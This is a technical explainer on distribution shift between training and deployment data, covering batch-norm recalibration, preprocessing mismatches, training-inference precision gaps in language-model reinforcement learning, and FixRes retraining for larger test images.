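# Correcting train-test distribution shift by brief adaptation at the deployment setting

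## Training data, deployment data and the ways they differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. Some shifts come from changes in the world, such as a disease spreading, a camera lens getting dirty or new products coming on the market. Engineers also cause shifts by preparing inputs one way for training and another way for use. Most standard image classifiers have a shift of this second kind, which lowers their accuracy even though the model, the task and the photographs are unchanged.

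Objects tend to appear larger in an image classifier's training data than in the images it processes in use. During training, the usual software cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to a fixed square, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. Because the rectangle covers only part of the photograph, the objects in it tend to come out large. The software cuts a different rectangle on each pass through the collection, which gives the classifier more variety from the same pictures. In use, the software resizes the whole photograph and keeps a square from the middle, where photographers tend to put their subject. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) calculates that an object in use can appear as small as a third of its size in training, with an average ratio of about 0.80. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters, has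 no built-in way to treat a small object like a large one. It has to learn that from examples, and the training examples mostly show larger objects.

Source data are the data a model trained on, as prepared for training. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives in use, as prepared by the system that serves it. Research papers call these "target data" and usually use a test set to represent them. Preprocessing means the fixed steps that turn a raw input into what the model receives, such as decoding a file, resizing and cropping. Augmentation means random changes that make training inputs more varied, and engineers normally turn it off in use. Both data definitions include "as prepared" because the horse photograph can become two different inputs when it is prepared for training and for deployment.

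### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is given the input. It also factors as p(y) · p(x | y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes between training and deployment.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. This is covariate shift because a cartoon cat is still a cat. The cropping mismatch is also covariate shift, because a horse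 that appears small is still a horse.

Under label shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The textbook's example is diagnosis: flu produces the same symptoms in January as in July, but more people have it in January. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. If 10% of all patients have flu in July, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If 40% have flu in January, that probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. A model trained on July's patients will therefore miss many cases in January.

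Concept shift changes the right answer for the same input. The same fizzy drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States, so a system that learned the word in one region gives the wrong word in another.

As a rule of thumb, Dive into Deep Learning suggests assuming covariate shift where the input causes the answer and label shift where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The chapter also gives an extreme case in which everyone starts calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The pictures stay the same, so only new labels could reveal that every answer is now wrong.

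Covariate shift is often harmless, but it can be hard to correct. The textbook describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or drinking. The textbook's writers, some of whom the company had asked for help, thought conventional methods were unlikely to correct this. The usual correction gives more weight to training examples that resemble deployment data, but the company had no samples from healthy older men.

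### Features, the final classifier and batch normalisation

The early layers of an image network turn the image into features, numbers that measure how strongly various learned patterns are present. A final classifier then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features and converts the scores into probabilities. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that is standard in this field's experiments, turns a 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 features at each position. The network averages each feature over the grid, and the classifier uses the resulting 2,048 numbers.

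The final classifier therefore has its own source data, the features that the early layers produced in training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, generalized this point by writing a network as one function applied to the output of another, ℓ = F₂(F₁(u)), and applying the term covariate shift to the inputs of F₂ alone. Touvron and colleagues measured such a shift in ResNet-50. When they fed it 64-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones, the grid shrank to 2 by 2, and the share of averaged features equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%. The classifier still had the weights it had learned from features in a different range. If this mismatch causes the loss in accuracy, it can be repaired without changing most of the network.

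Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced to speed up training, is a layer that keeps features in a steady range. For each feature x it computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the feature's mean and σ² its variance, so the layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The small constant ε keeps the division stable. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β, which let it undo the normalisation where that helps.

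In training, μ and σ² are computed from the current batch, the few dozen or few hundred images that the network processes together in one step. The weights change at every step and the features change with them, so a fixed mean would soon be out of date, and running the whole training set through the network each time would take too much computation. The learning algorithm also has to account for the normalisation when it adjusts the weights. When Ioffe and Szegedy computed the statistics outside that calculation, some weights could grow without limit while the output stayed the same, and in early experiments training diverged.

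At deployment, a batch normalization layer uses a stored mean and variance instead of computing them from the current batch. Otherwise the prediction for one image would depend on the other images in its batch, and a system that receives a single image would have no other images to use. As Wu and Johnson (2021) describe in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, most software obtains the stored values by keeping a moving average during training, for example nine tenths of the old value plus one tenth of the current batch's. The stored values therefore describe the source data, including the effects of random cropping.

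Suppose a feature had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in training, and a dirtier camera lens lowers these to 1 and 0.25. Normalising with the stored training statistics then gives the feature a mean of −2 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. Every later layer receives the distorted values, so its own stored statistics are wrong too. Normalising with the mean and variance of the new images restores the feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

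That replacement takes little work because, as Wu and Johnson stress, the stored statistics come from data, but gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error, does not change them. An engineer can therefore re-estimate them from new inputs without labels or further training. This is called recalibration, and it works only on networks that store such statistics, which not all do.

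### What is at hand decides the repair

Which adaptation methods an engineer can use depends more on the available data than on the kind of network. *Tent* (2020) groups the known settings by whether each needs source data, deployment data and labels.

Adaptation is easiest when the engineer still has the labelled source data and knows the deployment preprocessing. She can then apply that preprocessing to the source images and train briefly on the result, as Touvron and colleagues did with the cropping mismatch. This requires no deployment images, but it works only for differences in preparation that she can reproduce, so it would not correct for a sandstorm.

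Recalibration suits cases where the source data are gone, or the difference is in the world itself, but a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs is available. A hospital that installs a new X-ray machine, for example, soon has hundreds of images with the same peculiarities. Schneider and colleagues argue that this is common, and that tests in which a model must treat each distorted image as if it were the first it had seen understate what the model could do in many applications. They tested recalibration with as many as 50,000 images and as few as one, whose statistics they blended with the stored values.

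Adaptation is harder when unlabelled inputs arrive one after another and each needs an immediate answer, as when a car drives into a sandstorm, because the model has to change while it is in use. *Tent* adjusts the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. This pushes the network towards more confident answers, but confident answers can be wrong, and the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate as such updates continue.

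Some deployment inputs may have labels, because someone paid for them or because the right answer became known later. Labels permit ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of some or all of the weights, on the deployment inputs themselves. They are also the only remedy for a real change of concept. For gradual changes, which are usual in practice, Dive into Deep Learning recommends taking a few update steps from the existing weights rather than training from scratch. Even a handful of labels also helps the engineer check whether a repair worked, which cannot be measured directly without any.

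### The test sets and the mean corruption error

Most of the evidence on these repairs comes from one family of image collections.

- ImageNet is the parent of the family. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the yearly competition, begun in 2010, that made it the common yardstick. The usual version has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers report accuracy on 50,000 more.
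- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh collection of 10,000 photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original recipe as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, among them paintings, embroidery and toys. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them, against 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same classes.
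- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, threw out every candidate that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, so that network's dismal score on the set is there by construction. People get about 90% right.
- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had people photograph things at home against assigned backgrounds, at random rotations and from set viewpoints, and performance dropped by 40 to 45%. The terms of use forbid updating any model's parameters on the images, which on its face rules out updates of Tent's kind.
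- ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted copies of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each.

Researchers dispute how much accuracy drops on ImageNet-V2. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that puts the drop at only 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had already found that keeping only the easiest candidate images brought accuracies almost back to their original levels. An accuracy gap between two test sets may depend as much on how people chose the images as on the classifier.

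Results on ImageNet-C usually come as a mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others at the same nominal severity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an old network from 2012. For one type of corruption c, with E for the error rate of the network under test, A for AlexNet's, and the five severities as subscripts,

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

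The mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 types, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, ResNet-50 scores 76.7, and SqueezeNet, a small network, scores 104.4.

An mCE is easy to mistake for an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but misclassifies 60.8% of the corrupted images, according to the accuracy that Schneider and colleagues report, and when recalibration lowered its mCE by 14.5, its accuracy rose by 11.5 points. A lower mCE also doesn't necessarily mean that corruption does less damage, because a network that is more accurate on clean images will usually make fewer mistakes on corrupted ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed how much each network's accuracy fell from clean to corrupted images, again relative to AlexNet, and found negligible change between AlexNet and the ResNets by that measure. Some papers drop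 the comparison with AlexNet. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions instead of 15, so its figures cannot be compared directly with an mCE.

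## Locating the mismatch

When accuracy falls in deployment, the deployment code may be preparing inputs differently from the training code, or the inputs themselves may have changed. Often both have happened. Three accuracy scores from the unchanged model show how much each contributes.

1. Score held-out images through the training-side code. Held-out images come from the same collection as the source data but played no part in training. The training-side code is whatever produced the model's reported test accuracy.
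2. Score the same images through the deployment code, starting from the original files and not from copies that someone has already resized.
3. Score labelled deployment images through the deployment code.

Suppose the scores are 80%, 77% and 70%. The first two tests used the same photographs, so preprocessing or another part of the serving software caused the 3-point drop. The last two used the same code, so the data caused the other 7-point drop.

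The 3 points are easier to establish than the 7, because they depend only on the photographs that the model classifies differently in the two runs. If 80 of 2,000 photographs go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, the loss is 3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1 point. The deployment images are a separate sample, so the margin on the 7 points is wider, at about 3.4 points with 1,000 deployment images.

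The split cannot separate changed inputs from changed class proportions. Suppose the model gets 84% on the easier classes and 63% on the rest. If the easier classes make up two thirds of the held-out images, it scores 77%. If they make up one third of the deployment images, it scores 70%, a drop of 7 points even though the images within each class look the same. Measuring accuracy for each class helps distinguish the two causes, because a change in class proportions alone (pure label shift) leaves it unchanged.

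The split also does not measure any loss that all three scores share. One example is the loss from random cropping, which affects all three because ordinary test code already uses the central crop.

Engineers should correct preprocessing faults in code before they change any weights. A code fix recovers all the accuracy lost to the fault and needs no labels. A model fine-tuned to cope with the fault may lose accuracy again when someone corrects it.

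### Decoders, resizing and colour

*SysNoise* (2023) is a benchmark that tests how image models perform when deployment software differs from training software. It covers more than 20 models, each trained with one fixed set of software, and measures the drop in performance when one part is changed at a time. The tests used four JPEG decoders, 11 resizing methods, and conversion to and from YUV, a colour format common in video. Other tests stored the network's numbers in 16-bit floating point (FP16) or as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of the usual 32 bits, or changed how pooling layers, which shrink the feature grid, round the grid's size.

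These are the points of ImageNet accuracy lost by three models: ResNet-50; MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers; and ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Figures in brackets are for the worst resizing method.

| Change in use | ResNet-50 | MCUNet | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder, average | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Resizing method, average | 0.75 (1.69) | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.43 (0.74) |
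| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| FP16 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| INT8 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
| Rounding in pooling | 1.24 | not tested | not tested |
| Combined | 3.95 | 9.97 | 2.89 |

MCUNet has the largest combined drop in classification, at 9.97 points. The combined loss for ResNet-50 puts it behind the smaller ResNet-34 with its software unchanged. INT8 lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.06 points alone but by 1.09 on top of other changes, so the losses do not simply add up.

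Object detectors lost more. The mean average precision of one with a ResNet-50 backbone, a 0-to-100 score for finding and outlining objects, fell by 10.67 from 37.36. The decoder made almost no difference, but rounding in pooling lowered the score by 3.14, and a disagreement over whether to add 1 when computing box edges lowered it by 2.39. Neither problem is in the image-loading code, so an engineer who checks only that code would miss both.

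Decoders differ because the JPEG standard does not require them to produce identical pixels. Some use a faster, less accurate version of the main calculation. The colour constants also vary. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) shows that when computing red, the Pillow library multiplies one colour component by 1.402 and OpenCV multiplies it by 1.403. That difference alone changes a pixel's red value by at most one level out of 256 after rounding.

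Resizing methods can differ even when they share a name. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's "bilinear" resizing scored 76.6% when tested with the same method and 75.3% with OpenCV's "bilinear". With Pillow's "nearest" method, which copies the closest pixel instead of averaging neighbours, it scored 72.2%. If a deployment specification gives only the method's name, the score can therefore drop by more than a percentage point.

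Cruder mistakes lower accuracy more and can still go unnoticed. OpenCV loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while most other software uses red, green, blue. In *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*, Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018) swapped the order for six ImageNet models, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. A ResNet-50 still classified 63% of images correctly, a score that someone could easily blame on difficult deployment images. Leaving out the centre crop lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Putting the dimensions of the image array in the wrong order lowered it so far that the fault would be hard to miss.

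Both papers also warn about the order in which pixel values are converted from integers to decimals and normalised. They illustrate the problem with a single picture that looks visibly different when the order changes. But over the whole test set, Dakkak and colleagues measured a change of at most 0.02 points in either direction, so the order is one of the last things to check.

The quickest check is to run the same file through both versions of the code, save the array each one passes to the network, and subtract one array from the other. Differences along the edges of objects suggest resizing or colour conversion. If the arrays match but the predictions differ, the cause is inside the network or after it.

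If the deployment hardware has a decoder that can't be replaced, the fallback is to train the model briefly on source images decoded with it. For a model that must run on many platforms, *SysNoise* tested picking a resizing method at random for each training batch. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored between 75.8% and 76.4% across the six methods tested, while one trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%.

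Adaptation on unlabelled inputs was a poor substitute. The benchmark's designers applied Tent, which makes predictions more confident, to models with these faults. ResNet-50's average accuracy loss rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points with a changed decoder and from 0.75 to 4.67 with a changed resizing method. The only average improvement was a slight one, for the vision transformers on colour conversion. The designers suggest that the shifts were too small for adaptation to help. Some of the extra loss may come from Tent lowering accuracy on ordinary images, since the losses are measured from the unadapted model's accuracy.

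### Dropout and stale averages

Two other losses come from switching the network from training mode to inference mode, so they can appear in all three scores. An engineer can find them by scoring the same training images in both modes.

Dropout is one cause. In training it sets each feature to zero with probability 1 − p and divides the surviving features by p, which keeps the mean the same. In use it is off. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, worked out what this does to the variance. For a feature with mean c and variance v,

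variance in training = (c² + v)/p − c²

variance in use = v

With c = 0 and p = 0.5, the variance in training is twice the variance in use. A batch normalisation layer directly after the dropout has stored the larger variance, so in use its output has a standard deviation of about 0.71 instead of 1. This error can grow with depth.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. A 110-layer ResNet variant with a dropout rate of 0.5 misclassified 32.45% of the test images. When they re-estimated the stored statistics on the training images with dropout off, without changing any weights, the error fell to 26.57%. The same network without dropout had an error of 23.73%, so stale statistics account for about two thirds of the added error, and re-estimation cannot recover the rest. The position of the dropout also matters a great deal, since the error was only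 23.76% with a single dropout layer after the last batch normalisation layer, where dropout cannot make any stored variance wrong.

Stored averages can also be out of date without any dropout, because they include values from earlier weights. Wu and Johnson trained ResNet-50 on batches of 8,192 images, so the averages were rarely updated and the weights changed a lot between updates. After 30 passes through the data, the network's error rate was 52.8% with its stored averages and 39.4% with recomputed ones. After 100 passes, when the weights had settled, the rates were 24.0% and 23.7%. Stale averages are therefore more likely to be a problem in a model taken from the middle of training. With very small batches, however, recomputing the averages also helped a fully trained model, cutting its error rate from 35.5% to 32.0% when the layers normalised over only two images at a time.

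### Templates, precision and engines in language models

Text also goes through fixed steps before it reaches a language model. A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and tokenisation splits the text into numbered pieces called tokens. If the serving code uses a different template from the one used in training, the model receives the conversation in an unfamiliar format.

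A model's own template does not always give the best score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared prompts with and without each model's own template on 200 maths questions. Adding the template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually by a substantial amount. The experiment did not measure how using another model's template affects accuracy, but it shows that engineers should test the template rather than assume it helps. Other parts of the harness, the software around the model, can also change scores.

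Tokenisation faults are harder to see, because a conversation with a doubled start marker can look normal on screen. Comparing the token IDs that the training and serving code produce for the same conversation can reveal these faults.

Serving models at reduced precision has barely reduced accuracy in the tests so far. In *SysNoise*, FP16 changed the scores of OPT language models with up to 30 billion parameters by at most 0.16 points on four tests, and INT8 lowered them by at most 0.48. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. It scored 30.9% in FP16, 28.4% in 32-bit precision and 29.9% in BF16, a coarser 16-bit format now standard in training. The most precise format scored lowest, so the differences look like noise. Neither experiment covers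 4-bit formats.

However, accuracy can hide a problem with the model's probabilities. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) studied a method that returns a set of possible answers and uses calibration examples to decide how large the set must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. On MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, the sets contained the right answer 90.1% of the time when calibration and deployment used the same settings. When they used different sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, the rate fell to 84.2% on average and 71.9% in the worst pairing. Changing only the numerical precision also caused failures. Anyone who uses a confidence threshold should set it under the serving configuration.

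Reinforcement learning adds a mismatch during training. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To save time, developers usually generate the answers with a separate inference engine, such as vLLM. The engine and the training code load the same weights, but they round differently and add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training therefore adjusts the weights to work well in the training code, even though users will get their answers from the inference engine.

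The gap is tiny for most tokens. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average log-probability gap of 0.0008 nats per generated token for unmodified vLLM in BF16. Over an answer of 10,000 tokens, that adds up to 8 nats, or a factor of about 3,000 (e^8) in the probability of the whole answer.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the damage from mismatch by training a 30-billion-parameter model twice, once with vLLM and once with a purpose-built inference engine that matches the training code bit for bit. With vLLM, the reward on AIME 2024 problems reached 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With the matched engine, it reached 0.534. In a smaller test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update with vLLM, and none did with the matched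 engine. A rounding difference that hardly affects a finished model can ruin a model during training, because each update builds on the last.

Qi and colleagues blame BF16 for most of the mismatch. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, so small differences between the engines more often lead to different rounded values. They trained a model on 1,460 problems that it already solved some of the time. A standard method in BF16 peaked at 73% or 84% accuracy, depending on the training framework, and then collapsed. With FP16 in both engines, accuracy reached about 99%.

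Rounding only partly explains the mismatch in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding accounts for the many small disagreements, but that the rare large ones grow when the training and inference engines choose different experts. The two findings are compatible because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are chosen. Developers can record the inference engine's choices and make the training code use the same experts.

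The usual alternative leaves the engines unchanged and weights each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities. A few extreme ratios can dominate the update, so developers cap them. Yu and colleagues made the cap stricter for tokens the model was confident about, and got the best average among the methods they compared on three models. But weighting does not change which program runs the finished model. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, removing the difference worked better than compensating for it, as it did with images. Training in FP16 scored 39% on AIME 2024, while the best correction in BF16 scored 34%.

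An engineer can look for this fault by running the same tokens through both programs with the same weights and comparing the log-probabilities. The weights must match because the inference engine may be using an older copy, which *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as a separate cause with its own corrections. That paper describes the numerical gap as roughly constant during training, but Qi and colleagues saw it widen before runs collapsed, so the gap is worth measuring throughout.

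### Symptoms and first checks

Comparing arrays, token lists or log-probabilities takes little time and needs no labels, so it should come before any retraining.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The same images lose 10 points or more, but accuracy stays well above chance | Red and blue swapped | Display the array that the network receives |
| The same images score close to chance | Array dimensions in the wrong order | Compare the order of dimensions in both programs |
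| The same images lose a point or two | Different decoder or resizing method, or a missing crop | Subtract the two input arrays for one file |
| Input arrays match, but predictions differ | Precision, rounding in pooling, or box calculations | Run the deployment code at full precision, then compare layer by layer |
| Held-out images score the same in both programs, but deployment images score worse | Changed inputs, class proportions or right answers | Compare accuracy class by class |
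| Training images score worse when the network leaves training mode | Dropout before batch normalisation, or stale averages | Recompute the stored averages and score again |
| A language model does worse in the product than in testing on the same questions | Different template or tokenisation | Compare the lists of token numbers |
| Accuracy holds, but confidence thresholds fail | Different temperature or precision | Set the thresholds again under the serving configuration |
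| Reward rises and then collapses in reinforcement learning | Numerical mismatch between engines, or old weights in one of them | Compare log-probabilities for the same tokens and weights |

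## Retraining the last layers for a different image size

Random cropping lowers accuracy even when the training and deployment code both work as intended. Touvron and colleagues identified the cause in 2019 and proposed a fix now known as FixRes. The engineer gives the trained classifier larger images than it was trained on, then briefly retrains its last layers on training images prepared the same way. For a ResNet-50, FixRes raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.0%, and most of the gain came from the larger images. Later training recipes often include a similar high-resolution stage.

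### Object size in training and in use

Take a square photograph with sides of L pixels. In training, the software picks a random region that covers a share σ² of the photograph's area, so the region's sides are σL pixels long. It resizes the region to K by K pixels, which multiplies the width of every object by K/(σL). In use, the software resizes the whole photograph to S by S pixels, which multiplies every width by S/L. It then cuts out the centre, which changes no widths. Dividing the second factor by the first gives

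width in use / width in training = σ × S / K

The ratio of an object's width in use to its width in training is σS/K, which doesn't depend on the photograph's size. With the usual settings, S is 256 and K is 224. The software draws σ², the fraction of the photograph that the random region covers, uniformly between 0.08 and 1, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1, and the ratio lies between 0.32 and 1.14. The two widths are equal only if the region covers 77% of the photograph. About three quarters of the random regions are smaller than that, and they make the object larger in training than in use.

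Because σ² is uniform and σ is not, the mean of σ is

(2/3) × (1³ − 0.28³) / (1² − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71

The mean ratio is therefore 0.71 × 256/224, or about 0.81. Touvron and colleagues give it as 0.80 and conclude that test images should be 1/0.80 = 1.25 times larger. The resized photograph grows from 256 to 320 pixels and the central crop from 224 to 280. Both have to grow because a 224-pixel crop from a 320-pixel photograph would show only about half of the photograph's area and could cut off part of the object.

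The factor of 1.25 is approximate. Averaging the inverse ratio, which measures how much larger objects appear in training than in use, gives 1.36 instead and a crop of about 305 pixels. The derivation also treats every photograph and every random region as square.

One of the paper's formulas for this calculation is wrong. The printed formula for the sides of the random region gives it an area of σ times the photograph's, but the paper's first equation holds only if the area is σ² times the photograph's. The version in the conference proceedings has the same conflict. The correct factor is σ². *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) describes the same cropping with an area share between 0.08 and 1, and 0.28 is the square root of 0.08. An engineer who used the misprinted formula would get a mean ratio of about 0.95 and choose images of about 235 pixels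 instead of 280.

The best measured size, 288 pixels, is the multiple of 32 closest to the predicted 280. With no retraining, a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at 224, 78.0% at 256, 78.4% at 288, 78.3% at 320 and 77.7% at 384. Touvron and colleagues chose multiples of 32 because ResNet-50 shrinks an image 32-fold to produce its final grid. When they raised the size one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and dropped sharply just after 256.

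Networks trained at other sizes also did better on larger images:

| Training size | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2% | 68.2% at 128 |
| 128 | 73.3% | 75.7% at 224 |
| 160 | 75.1% | 77.3% at 224 |
| 224 | 77.0% | 78.4% at 288 |
| 384 | 78.2% | 78.8% at 448 |

The mismatch in object size is the same in every row, so the larger gains in the top rows probably come partly from detail that very small images lack. Morlier, Léonardon and Gripon (2025), in *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems*, repeated the experiment with a newer training recipe and four training sizes from 64 to 176 pixels. They also found that accuracy was highest at a size larger than the training size.

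To check that random cropping causes the effect, Touvron and colleagues trained another set of networks on crops of a fixed size, which removes most of the variation in object size. The network trained this way at 224 pixels scored 74.6% at 224, 75.2% at 256 and 71.7% at 384. It lost 2.9 points between 224 and 384, whereas the randomly cropped network gained 0.7. *Resolution Switchable Networks* reports a similar result for networks that run at several image sizes: reducing the mismatch shrank both the gains at large sizes and the losses at the smallest.

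Random cropping is thus the main cause but perhaps not the only one, since the network trained with fixed crops still gained 0.6 points at 256. That network was also 2.4 points less accurate at 224 than the one trained with random crops, so dropping random crops from training would reduce accuracy more than the mismatch does.

### What a larger image does to the features

Enlarging the image corrects the size of the objects but changes the features that reach the final classifier. Each convolutional filter covers the same number of pixels at any image size, so the filters are largely unaffected. Average pooling, which averages each feature over the final grid, is affected more because that grid grows from 49 positions at 224 pixels to 196 at 448.

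An average over more positions varies less, and it is zero only if the feature is zero everywhere on the grid. At 64 pixels, the share of pooled features above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%, and the share of zeros also rose. At 448 pixels, both shares fell. Either change gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs. Beyond 288 pixels, this disturbance may outweigh any further benefit from larger objects, which would explain why accuracy peaks at that size and then falls.

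If the changed distribution were the whole problem, rescaling the features would solve it without retraining. Touvron and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they fitted a Fréchet distribution to the pooled features at the old and new image sizes, then shifted and stretched the new features to match the old ones. The fit was almost perfect, but accuracy stayed at 78.4% at 288 pixels and fell from 76.6% to 76.5% at 448.

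In the main text, Touvron and colleagues claim a small improvement from this correction, but in the appendix they write that accuracy does not improve on the baseline. The appendix is more reliable because it gives the measurements, which show no improvement.

The second attempt matched the distribution of each feature separately, just before the network's last ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points at 64 pixels but lowered it by 0.7 at 288 and by 0.9 at 384. The main text suggests that the first correction failed because it treated all features alike, but that can't explain the second failure, since the second correction treated them separately. Matching the distribution at one late point is not enough here, although re-estimating the statistics of every batch normalisation layer does help against some other shifts. The classifier has to learn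 new weights for the features, which requires labels.

### The retraining procedure

The labels can come from the original training set, so the procedure requires no deployment images.

1. List candidate image sizes, in multiples of 32 for a ResNet, from the training size up to about 1.7 times that size. Keep the ratio between the resized photograph and the central crop constant.
2. Score the unchanged model at each size on held-out images. This shows what larger images achieve by themselves.
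3. Freeze the body of the network, leaving only the last batch normalisation layer and the final classifier free to change.
4. Train those two layers on the source images, prepared with the deployment resizing and central crop instead of random crops. Touvron and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.008, compared with 0.2 in the original training, and made 60 passes through the data, dividing the rate by ten every 30 passes.
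5. Repeat the retraining at the old image size as a control.
6. Compare the results on held-out images that played no part in choosing the size.

Some software updates the stored batch normalisation statistics whenever the network is in training mode, even in layers whose weights are frozen. The engineer should put those layers in inference mode to keep the statistics fixed during the retraining.

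Touvron and colleagues used light augmentation during retraining (horizontal flips, small sideways shifts and colour changes), which raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.1 points.

*FixRes* (Paul, 2021) provides working code for the Keras library. Its example uses 3,303 photographs of flowers for training and 367 for testing, which is too few to show whether the method works. The network scored 75.5% at 128 pixels and 75.2% after retraining for 224 pixels, a difference of one photograph. A second network, trained at 224 pixels from the start, scored 71.4%, and Paul concludes that FixRes performs better. But the second network had scored 78.2% one pass through the training data earlier, so the comparison depends on when training happened to stop.

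Anyone who reuses Paul's code should also first change its resize and crop sizes to match those of the deployed system. The code resizes each photograph to 392 pixels and then cuts out the central 224, so the network receives only about a third of the picture.

### How much each step gains

The following scores are for a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels. The last two columns show it after retraining with deployment-style preprocessing.

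| Image size in use | Unchanged | Classifier retrained | Classifier and last batch normalisation retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 288 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 77.9% | 78.4% |

Without retraining, enlarging the images to 288 pixels raises accuracy by 1.4 points, from 77.0% to 78.4%. Enlarging them to 384 pixels and retraining the last layers adds another 0.6 points. At 384 pixels, retraining improves accuracy by 1.3 points, but about half of that only recovers the accuracy that the unchanged network loses when the images grow from 288 to 384 pixels.

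The row for 224 pixels is the control. The same retraining at the original size gained only 0.1 points, so extra training does not explain the improvement. The retraining images in that run already contained objects at their deployment size, so new weights in the last layers do little to correct the mismatch in object size. The larger image corrects that mismatch, and the retraining adjusts for the changes in features that the larger image causes.

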